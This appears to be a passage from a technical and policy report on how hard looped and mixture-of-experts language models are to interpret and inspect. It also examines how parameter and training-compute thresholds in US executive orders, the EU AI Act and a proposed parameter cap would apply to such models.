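Lu and colleagues looked for hidden steps in 67 sums that Huginn got right and whose intermediate and final results were both single digits. If the model worked through 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, 6 should appear near the top of its list of likely tokens before 7 does. In the tests, both results rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final result was usually ahead. More passes didn't help much with harder problems either. Without written reasoning, Huginn's score on GSM8K rose from 3.1 per cent with four passes to 4.9 per cent with 32, while written reasoning raised it to at least 24.9 per cent.

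The two findings are compatible because Cui and Ye tracked which answer was ahead, while Lu and colleagues looked for the steps that led to it. A monitor could log the readout after each pass, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there, but not why the leading answer changed. Lu and colleagues' negative result isn't conclusive. A sum as short as 2 × 3 + 1 may not need a separate intermediate step, and they accept that their tools could have missed a subtler form of reasoning.

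Other work shows that readouts can mislead in both directions, including by making useful content look like nothing. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) estimates how a small change in an intermediate vector would affect a later one, and uses this to translate the earlier vector into words. The first three passes seemed to contain only punctuation when the later vector was Ouro's final state, but meaningful content appeared from the second pass onwards when the later vector was the state at the end of each pass.

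The opposite mistake is to assume that a model calculated a number because the number can be read from its state. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) compared prompts that differ in a single token and found that digits copied from the question show up in the model's state at the end of the prompt, both in two Ouro models and in two ordinary ones. An inspector who finds a 6 in a looped model's state therefore can't assume that the model has just worked out 2 × 3.

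Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, have a similar problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on a version of Ouro could predict whether its answer would be correct before it gave one. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, the model's confidence in its tokens and some simple facts about the question predicted this as well as the probes did.

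How much an inspector can learn from the later passes also depends on how often they change the prediction. Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight looped models and recorded the pass after which each token's top prediction stopped changing. In six of them, including four versions of Ouro, 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens kept the same top prediction after the first pass. In Huginn only 33 per cent did, and reaching 90 per cent took 8 to 11 of 16 passes.

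This suggests a practical way to monitor the loop in a model like Ouro. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, later passes would change roughly 110 to 240 predictions, and inspectors could concentrate on those. The later passes matter even though they leave most predictions unchanged. The reasoning version of Ouro is far better at competition mathematics with two passes than with one, so a minority of tokens may determine whether a solution works. Olszowiec and colleagues let the models write every token with all their passes, so their results don't show what would happen if the loop stopped early.

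### Whether a repeated layer keeps the same job

Looping leaves fewer distinct parts to explain, but each part becomes harder to describe if it does something different on every pass. Gao and colleagues, who developed Loopie, argue that this is likely when a model loops its whole stack of layers. If a stack of 48 layers runs twice, its third layer acts at depths 3 and 51, on vectors that have had very different amounts of processing. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason to run each layer twice in a row, but they didn't measure what the layers do.

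Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, did measure it in four looped models. Ordinary transformers tend to work in stages. Some layers mix information between tokens, the middle ones build up a representation of the meaning, and the last ones refine the prediction. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models go through such stages on every pass through the loop. The stages in Ouro resemble those of Meta's Llama models, although Ouro was trained as a looped model from the start. Huginn also repeats a regular cycle, but not one known from ordinary models. Layers at different points in the cycle hold different kinds of information, which may help explain the results of Lu and colleagues.

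A layer can do the same job on each pass only if its inputs remain similar. In Huginn and two of the other models, the output of each layer quickly approached a fixed point, a vector that further passes hardly change. Ouro's vectors kept drifting. In models that don't rescale the vector after each layer, Blayney and colleagues write the update from one pass to the next as:

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·e + R(xₜ, e)

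Here x is the state, e is the input that the model feeds in on every pass, A and B are learned matrices, and R is everything the layers add. To see what makes the state settle, they trained small models in which a single number ρ replaced A. At ρ = 0.25, the part of the state carried over directly shrinks to a quarter on each pass, while at ρ = 1 it doesn't shrink. All the models trained with at most 16 passes. At ρ = 0.25 the layers kept their roles for up to 128 passes, but at ρ = 1 the layers' behaviour drifted and the models' predictions got worse.

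An explanation of Huginn's twentieth pass is therefore likely to hold for its fortieth. An explanation of Ouro running four passes may not hold when it runs eight, so inspectors would have to repeat some of their work if an operator raised the loop count.

Olszowiec and colleagues tested the question more directly with attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention step to gather information from earlier tokens. They used eight statistics to describe where each head attends, then compared how much a head changes between passes with how much different heads differ from one another. A score of 0 means that a head's role stays fixed, and 1 means that a head differs from itself across passes as much as it differs from other heads. The eight models scored between 0.02 and 0.44. The smaller Ouro had the highest score, which fell to 0.24 when the researchers removed the drift that all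 heads share.

This is good evidence against the idea that a looped head takes on an entirely new role on each pass, though it covers only one layer per model and none of the feed-forward weights. Blayney and colleagues found one exception in Ouro's early layers. On later passes, these layers have to turn a vector that is almost ready to become a word back into a form that the rest of the stack can use. They don't need to do this on the first pass. Huginn's loop doesn't need to do it at all, because the model has separate entry and exit layers.

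A looped model is probably easier to explain than a model of the same depth whose layers are all distinct, because it has fewer parts and the inspector can read its state after every pass. It is probably harder to explain than the same weights run once, because there are more steps to follow. The second comparison is the relevant one for a parameter cap, because a developer who has reached the cap can still add passes.

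### What idle experts add to an inspection

An MoE is already divided into experts, which an inspector can switch off one at a time. DeepMind's illustrative MoE has 28 layers of 64 experts, or 1,792 experts. Testing each one alone would be manageable, but testing every pair would take 1.6 million trials. Each layer uses eight experts at a time, and there are 4.4 billion possible sets of eight in a single layer.

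The division would help more if each expert had a clear meaning of its own. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI suggest a reason to expect this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They argue that a model that leaves most of its weights unused in each forward pass may have less need to mix unrelated computations in the same weights. They present this as a direction for future work and didn't test it.

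Even a clear label would explain only part of what an expert does. If the router sent all dates to one expert, an inspector would know when that expert runs but not how it transforms the vectors. Each expert in DeepMind's design has about 50 million weights, nearly as many as the entire language model Pythia-70m.

An inspector who follows a single answer can mostly ignore the idle experts, apart from explaining why the router didn't select them. But ruling out a behaviour altogether means accounting for those experts too, which for Mistral Large 4 involves about 21 times as many weights as following one token. Running more test text only partly helps. If the load is balanced, each expert in DeepMind's design processes about one token in eight, so a few pages of text would activate all of them, but they could still behave differently on some rare input that the text doesn't contain.

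### Setting most weights to zero

OpenAI's researchers instead reduced the number of connections between the parts of a network. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron is then connected to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many places. An MoE is still dense in this sense, because nearly all the weights in its experts are non-zero.

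Researchers measured interpretability by writing 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a set level, then counted the remaining connections. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal for an opening quotation mark and another for its type, single or double. A later attention step finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Dense models of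 similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence that researchers understand a model than a small circuit alone.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also varied the total number of weights, including those set to zero, separately from the number of non-zero weights. With the total fixed, fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the total while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model more capable. A parameter cap that counted the zeros would therefore work against interpretability here by ruling out the larger model with the simpler circuits.

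Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their test for single weights to one of these sparse models and to a pair of story-writing models with the same architecture, one sparse and one dense:

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The pair of story models is the best evidence, because the other two also differ in their training text. Sparse training made weights about six times as likely to have a simple rule, but even in the best model 85 per cent of the non-zero weights had no such rule.

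However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Under a cap of 25 billion FLOP per token, a sparse model would perform like a dense one with roughly 12 to 125 million parameters. Their developers also had trouble keeping the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and the translated change made the dense model much more likely to write the other type. So far this has worked only for simple behaviours in a four-layer model.

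### Comparisons that change one quantity

These results don't support using a small parameter count as a proxy for interpretability. Pythia-70m is tiny but still mostly unexplained, and of two sparse models with the same number of connections, the larger was easier to understand. Fewer weights leave less to explain, but how a model uses them can matter more.

Most studies compare models that differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to tell whether a parameter cap or a per-token compute cap would do more for interpretability. For example, the eight looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues examined come from four groups, with different training text and vocabularies. Blayney and colleagues made one closer comparison, between Parcae, a looped model, and a twin with the same number of parameters that ran its loop only once. Each pass of Parcae went through much the same stages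 as the twin. This suggests that extra passes needn't change how a model organises its computation, but it doesn't show how much harder they make its answers to trace.

A fuller test could use the small, looped and full-depth models that Saunshi and colleagues trained. Measuring circuit sizes in all three would separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more weights. Comparing a dense model with an MoE that uses the same FLOP per token would similarly test what inactive weights add.

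## Parameter counts and training compute in law and in proposed caps

The AI rules that the United States adopted in 2023 and the European Union adopted in 2024 place extra duties on developers of models above a certain size, but do not ban those models. Both sets of rules mention parameter counts, but their numerical thresholds are mostly based on training compute. Some people have proposed an outright cap on parameters, which would in some ways be easier to check but also easier to evade.

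### "Tens of billions of parameters" in a US order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in the Federal Register, defined a class of "dual-use foundation models". A model belonged to the class only if it met all of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally without human labels.
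- It contained "at least tens of billions of parameters".
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as designing biological weapons, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

A model therefore couldn't fall within the class on size alone, and a dangerous model with too few parameters fell outside it. The order didn't specify total or active parameters. The ordinary MoE that Gao and colleagues compared with Loopie has 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, so it would meet the size condition only if total parameters were counted. It's also unclear where "tens of billions" begins, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers Gemma 3 12B or Loopie, which has 20 billion. Repeating layers doesn't increase either count, so Huginn, which stores 3.5 billion parameters,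 would fall outside the class even though it can do as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 50 billion.

The order defined a floating-point operation more exactly, as any mathematical operation or assignment that involves floating-point numbers. Read literally, this includes storing a result as well as multiplying and adding, which would raise the usual figure of two operations per weight. The order's main compute threshold was 10²⁶ operations, according to *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). For models trained on biological sequences, such as proteins or DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

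President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead tells agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capability and use them to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". Companies decide whether to let the government examine a covered model before release.

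### A billion parameters in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines by the range of tasks they can perform, with no numerical threshold. Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists parameter count as one possible sign of generality among others. As the European Commission quotes it, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as general.

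The number of parameters is also one of the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model as one with "systemic risk". The other criteria include the size of the data set, training compute and the kinds of input and output, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A high parameter count can therefore support a designation but needn't decide it. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

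Recital 98 doesn't distinguish total from active parameters either, but the choice matters less at such a low figure. Among the models discussed so far, only a few small ones have a total count above that figure and an active count below it. One is Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters.

The numbers that decide most cases measure compute:

| Text | Parameters | Training compute | Consequence |
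|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | tens of billions, as one of several conditions | 10²⁶ operations | reporting to the government |
| AI Act, recital 98, and Commission guidelines | 1 billion | 10²³ FLOP | the model normally counts as general-purpose |
| AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | one criterion for designation | 10²⁵ FLOP | presumption of systemic risk |

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP still stands, since the consolidated text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk shows no amendment as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. It listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities in an internal note, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But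 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

### Why the Commission counts operations

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

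The Commission says it prefers compute to parameters because training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by training examples, so one threshold can replace two. It chose 10²³ floating-point operations as the amount that developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model of exactly that size would reach the threshold after training on 16.7 trillion tokens, according to the formula 6ND.

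The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission had based this figure partly on models that academic groups and non-profits trained only for research, but later decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

Its revised list of eight reference models shows that the compute threshold only loosely matches the parameter count in recital 98. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital mentions, but training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

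The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions. A system that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, while a model below 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. *Recital 111* of the Act, which covers the higher threshold, describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability at the time the law took effect, and calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

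### Idle experts and repeated layers in the compute count

The guidelines are clearer than either parameter threshold about how to count MoEs and looped models. Their general formula multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so it excludes experts that are idle during a pass and counts a looped layer every time it runs.

The Commission also gives a simpler formula for training compute, C ≈ 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, but offers it only for some large dense language models. The formula would overstate the compute used to train an MoE and understate the compute used to train a looped model. For Huginn, a looped model, it gives a figure well below the guideline threshold, while the general formula gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

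A footnote gives a test for whether a dense model is large enough for the simple formula, but the test seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. For a context of 128,000 tokens, that is about 10,700, which practically every language model exceeds. The test makes sense if it refers to the model's width instead. By the attention formula from Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of computation for attention to computation for the weights in a transformer of standard shape is context length ÷ (12 × width). Gemma 3 27B has a width of 5,376, so it would pass the test as written but fail if the test used width. The general formula avoids the problem because it counts all operations, including those in attention.

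Loops also raise the question of who is responsible when someone changes a model after its original training. The European Commission treats the original developer's later work as part of the same model's life, so the compute used to train a loop into the model counts towards its total. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Z.ai's test of a looped 30-billion-parameter model used about 10 per cent more compute than the ordinary version, so an outside company that made a similar change to an open model would probably stay below the limit. An operator who raised the loop count without any training would add nothing to training compute.

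### Three models trained on 15 trillion tokens

Three invented models show how the thresholds work. The first is dense and has one trillion parameters. The second is an MoE with the same total but only 32 billion active parameters. The third stores 20 billion parameters and runs all its layers four times. Each trains on 15 trillion tokens, and the calculation leaves out attention:

- Dense: 6 × 1 trillion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP
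- MoE: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion = 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Looped: 6 × (4 × 20 billion) × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| | Dense | MoE | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 billion |
| FLOP per token in use | 2 trillion | 64 billion | 160 billion |
| At least 1 billion parameters (recital 98) | yes | yes | yes |
| Tens of billions of parameters (revoked US order) | yes | yes | borderline |
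| Above 10²³ FLOP (Commission guidelines) | yes | yes | yes |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act) | yes | no | no |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP (revoked US order) | no | no | no |

The EU would presume systemic risk only for the dense model, although the MoE stores just as many parameters. The looped model stores a fiftieth as many parameters as the MoE but takes 2.5 times as much compute to train. If the MoE's developer calculated training compute as 6PD using total parameters, the result would be 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 31 times too high, and the model would seem to exceed the threshold. The same mistake for the looped model would give 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the true figure.

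The results also depend on the amount of text. The next table gives the number of training tokens at which each model would cross a threshold:

| Threshold | Dense | MoE | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 17 billion | 520 billion | 210 billion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 trillion | 52 trillion | 21 trillion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 17 trillion | 520 trillion | 210 trillion |

If the dense model were trained on 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, training would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. The model's stored size and computation per token would stay the same, so a limit on training compute caps neither. The model would be worse, but a developer could train it further later, and the additional compute would then bring it over the threshold.

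In practice, the supply of text loosely links training compute to computation per token. The largest training set among the Commission's reference models has 36 trillion tokens. With that much text, a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP only if it uses weights about 46 billion times per token, which takes about 93 billion FLOP. The invented MoE would still be below the threshold, and the looped model would be above it. For developers with a similar amount of text, the threshold works somewhat like a limit on average computation per token, at least until they repeat the text or generate more. It doesn't limit total parameters in this way, because a developer can keep adding idle experts with almost no increase in training compute.

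### A proposal to cap model size

The forum post *Cap Model Size for AI Safety* proposes a hard limit of perhaps a couple of hundred billion parameters. Neither the US order nor the AI Act contains such a limit. The post argues that intelligence has diminishing returns, and that people would lose little by stopping at an AI with an IQ of 150 because it could do almost all human tasks, except possibly scientific research. Standard software for training and running models, such as PyTorch, would enforce the cap.

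Replies to the post raise several objections:

- The returns may not diminish. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent could matter enormously in medicine or on the roads, and developers could then argue that the cap was killing people.
- Nobody knows how capable a model of a given size can become. Early models are unlikely to be within a factor of 10, or even 100, of the most efficient design.
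- Much of the software is open source, so people who want a larger model could remove the limit. They could also run a few layers at a time, so that no running fragment exceeded it.
- Developers might turn to kinds of AI that don't have parameters in the usual sense.

Another commenter proposes limiting the size of the graphics chips that companies can freely sell. The author agrees that this would be easier to enforce, but worries that it would affect people who only want to train simple models and wouldn't directly cap model size. The author accepts many of the other objections, but replies that these problems are easier to solve than making AI safe by technical means.

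The objection about efficiency has the best evidence. Hooker found that the average score of the best model with at most 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from 39 to 77 per cent in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Leaderboard scores can rise because developers train towards the tests, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large. A fixed parameter cap would therefore admit more capable models each year, though Li's evidence suggests it would restrict stored knowledge for longer.

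Loops add another problem, which the post and its replies don't mention. A cap of 200 billion parameters would exclude GLM-5.4 and Mistral Large 4 but allow a dense model of that size, which needs 400 billion FLOP per token, about four times as much as either. Running the dense model's layers four times would raise its computation to 1.6 trillion FLOP per token without adding parameters. If the exchange rate between loops and parameters that Schwethelm and colleagues measured in small models also held at this size, the looped model would perform like one with about 380 billion parameters, nearly twice the limit.

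The objection that a developer could run a model a few layers at a time is weaker, because this would evade only a check on what is in memory at one moment. All the weights still have to be stored somewhere, and a cap could count every weight that helps produce an answer. Dividing work between separate models is harder to rule out. Two models of 150 billion parameters each that check each other's work would both comply, and a law would have to specify when they count as one. Hooker points out the same weakness in compute thresholds, because companies often sell systems in which several models process an input in turn.

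A dense model of 200 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after training on 8.3 trillion tokens. If training compute were capped at that level, the developer could train a smaller model for longer or switch to a sparse one. A parameter cap would let training continue indefinitely. A compute cap would restrict the few companies that can afford large training runs but wouldn't stop anyone from using an existing model, whereas a parameter cap would also apply to anyone who runs a copy.

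### How an inspector could check each limit

An inspector with the model file can check total parameters most directly. Weight files normally list each matrix's dimensions and number format, so the inspector can multiply each matrix's dimensions and add the results. File size gives a rough check, but an inspector who doesn't know the number format could be wrong by a factor of four. At two bytes per weight, 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, but they take up only 100 gigabytes if the developer has rounded each weight to four bits. The inspector also has to identify duplicates, since a developer can store a shared layer once or write out a copy for every place it runs.

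Without the file, an inspector could look at memory use, which sets an upper limit on the number of weights held in that memory. But memory also holds attention data, which in Ouro 2.6B can take up several times as much space as the weights. Lookup tables such as Engram's can be stored in another part of the machine.

Computation per token is harder to check because the model file doesn't determine it. For Huginn, an inspector needs to know how many passes the operator has set. For other models, the inspector also needs the exit threshold, the routing rule and the context length. The inspector must check the software in use too, because released code may ignore a setting, as Ouro's does. An operator can change most of these after an inspection. The inspector also has to know whether the cap applies to the average token or to the one that uses the most computation. Redwood Research wants companies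 to disclose depth relative to a public model, and checking that would also require the running configuration.

A measurement of speed could help. A chip can't do more arithmetic than its peak performance allows, so:

FLOP per token ≤ peak FLOP per second of all the chips ÷ tokens processed per second

The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. If one H100 processes 20,000 tokens per second, the model uses at most about 49 billion FLOP per token, whatever the operator reports. At 1,000 tokens per second, the upper bound is 989 billion, but the model may use much less because chips often wait for data from memory when they generate text.

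Training compute leaves no reliable trace in the file. The dense model in the example would be the same size after 1.5 trillion tokens as after 15 trillion. An inspector instead needs records from the training run. The guidelines accept an estimate based on the design or one based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak performance of each chip and U the average share of that peak used. One of the Commission's reference models, an image generator, took 200,000 hours of chip time. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50 per cent use, that is about 10²³ FLOP.

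Developers may use any method they expect to be accurate to within 30 per cent, and must document their assumptions. Those assumptions can greatly affect the estimate. For another reference model, a language model with one billion parameters, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 370,000 chip hours at 50 per cent utilisation. By the formula 6PD, using that much compute would take about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest training set in the list. The chips probably ran less efficiently than the estimate assumes, or spent some of the time on other work.

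An advantage of training compute is that developers have to plan it in advance. Under the guidelines, they should estimate it before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

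| Limit | Evidence an inspector needs | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | the complete set of weight files | missing tables, duplicate layers, unclear number format |
| FLOP per token | the running software, its settings and the context length | settings that change after the inspection |
| Training compute | training records or chip use | wrong assumptions about efficiency, unreported stages |

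### The case against fixed compute thresholds

Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, considers the compute thresholds in the US order and the AI Act shortsighted and unlikely to reduce risk, mainly because the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Better data, better training methods and new architectures let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. Much of a model's usefulness also comes from techniques applied after training. Writing out reasoning, searching documents or choosing the best of many answers can greatly improve results without adding to training compute.

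She also argues that researchers can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so nobody can justify 10²⁵ over a higher or lower number. None of the policies included a reason for its threshold, and in 2024 no model in use met the US one. She considers the lower threshold for biological models no better justified. The model xTrimoPGLM had already passed it by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

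Hooker's comparisons of small and large models are stronger evidence against a parameter cap than against a compute threshold. A small model can do well because its developer trained it on far more text, which raises training compute but not the parameter count. Her point about computation after training applies to both measures. A per-token compute cap would limit extra passes through a loop, but not longer written reasoning.

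She raises a separate problem with how policies count MoE operations, and recommends including all of them. If she means every operation performed in training, the hypothetical MoE stays at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because each token trains only the experts it uses. If she means counting every expert for every token, the figure rises to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines, published a year after her essay, support the first reading.

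In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) treat such gaps as problems that better accounting can reduce. They quote an argument by Heim and Koessler that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that outsiders can verify it early in a model's development. Their own proposals include itemised reports that auditors can check, regular updates and a separate threshold for cost. They would also count multiplications by zero if the hardware performs them, so the zeros in weight-sparse models like those OpenAI trained for interpretability would not lower the compute count.

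Casper and colleagues disagree with the European Commission about how to count compute in distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission counts the operations that generate private training data but lets developers leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Casper and colleagues would count both, because the larger model's training is part of what makes the small one capable. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under 6 million dollars left out the cost of the model it learned from. The Commission's rule is easier to apply when the larger model belongs to another company, but it gives developers an incentive to move compute into a model they never release.

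Better accounting doesn't answer Hooker's objection that a fixed number goes out of date. Events since 2024 support this objection, although she complained that the thresholds covered almost no models, and the number is now growing. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on what competitors released.

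The AI Act already contains part of this idea. Its threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as the field advances. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power matters more than the threshold for the invented MoE and looped model, since both could be highly capable without reaching it. But the Commission would first have to learn what they can do, and their developers wouldn't have to notify it based on compute.
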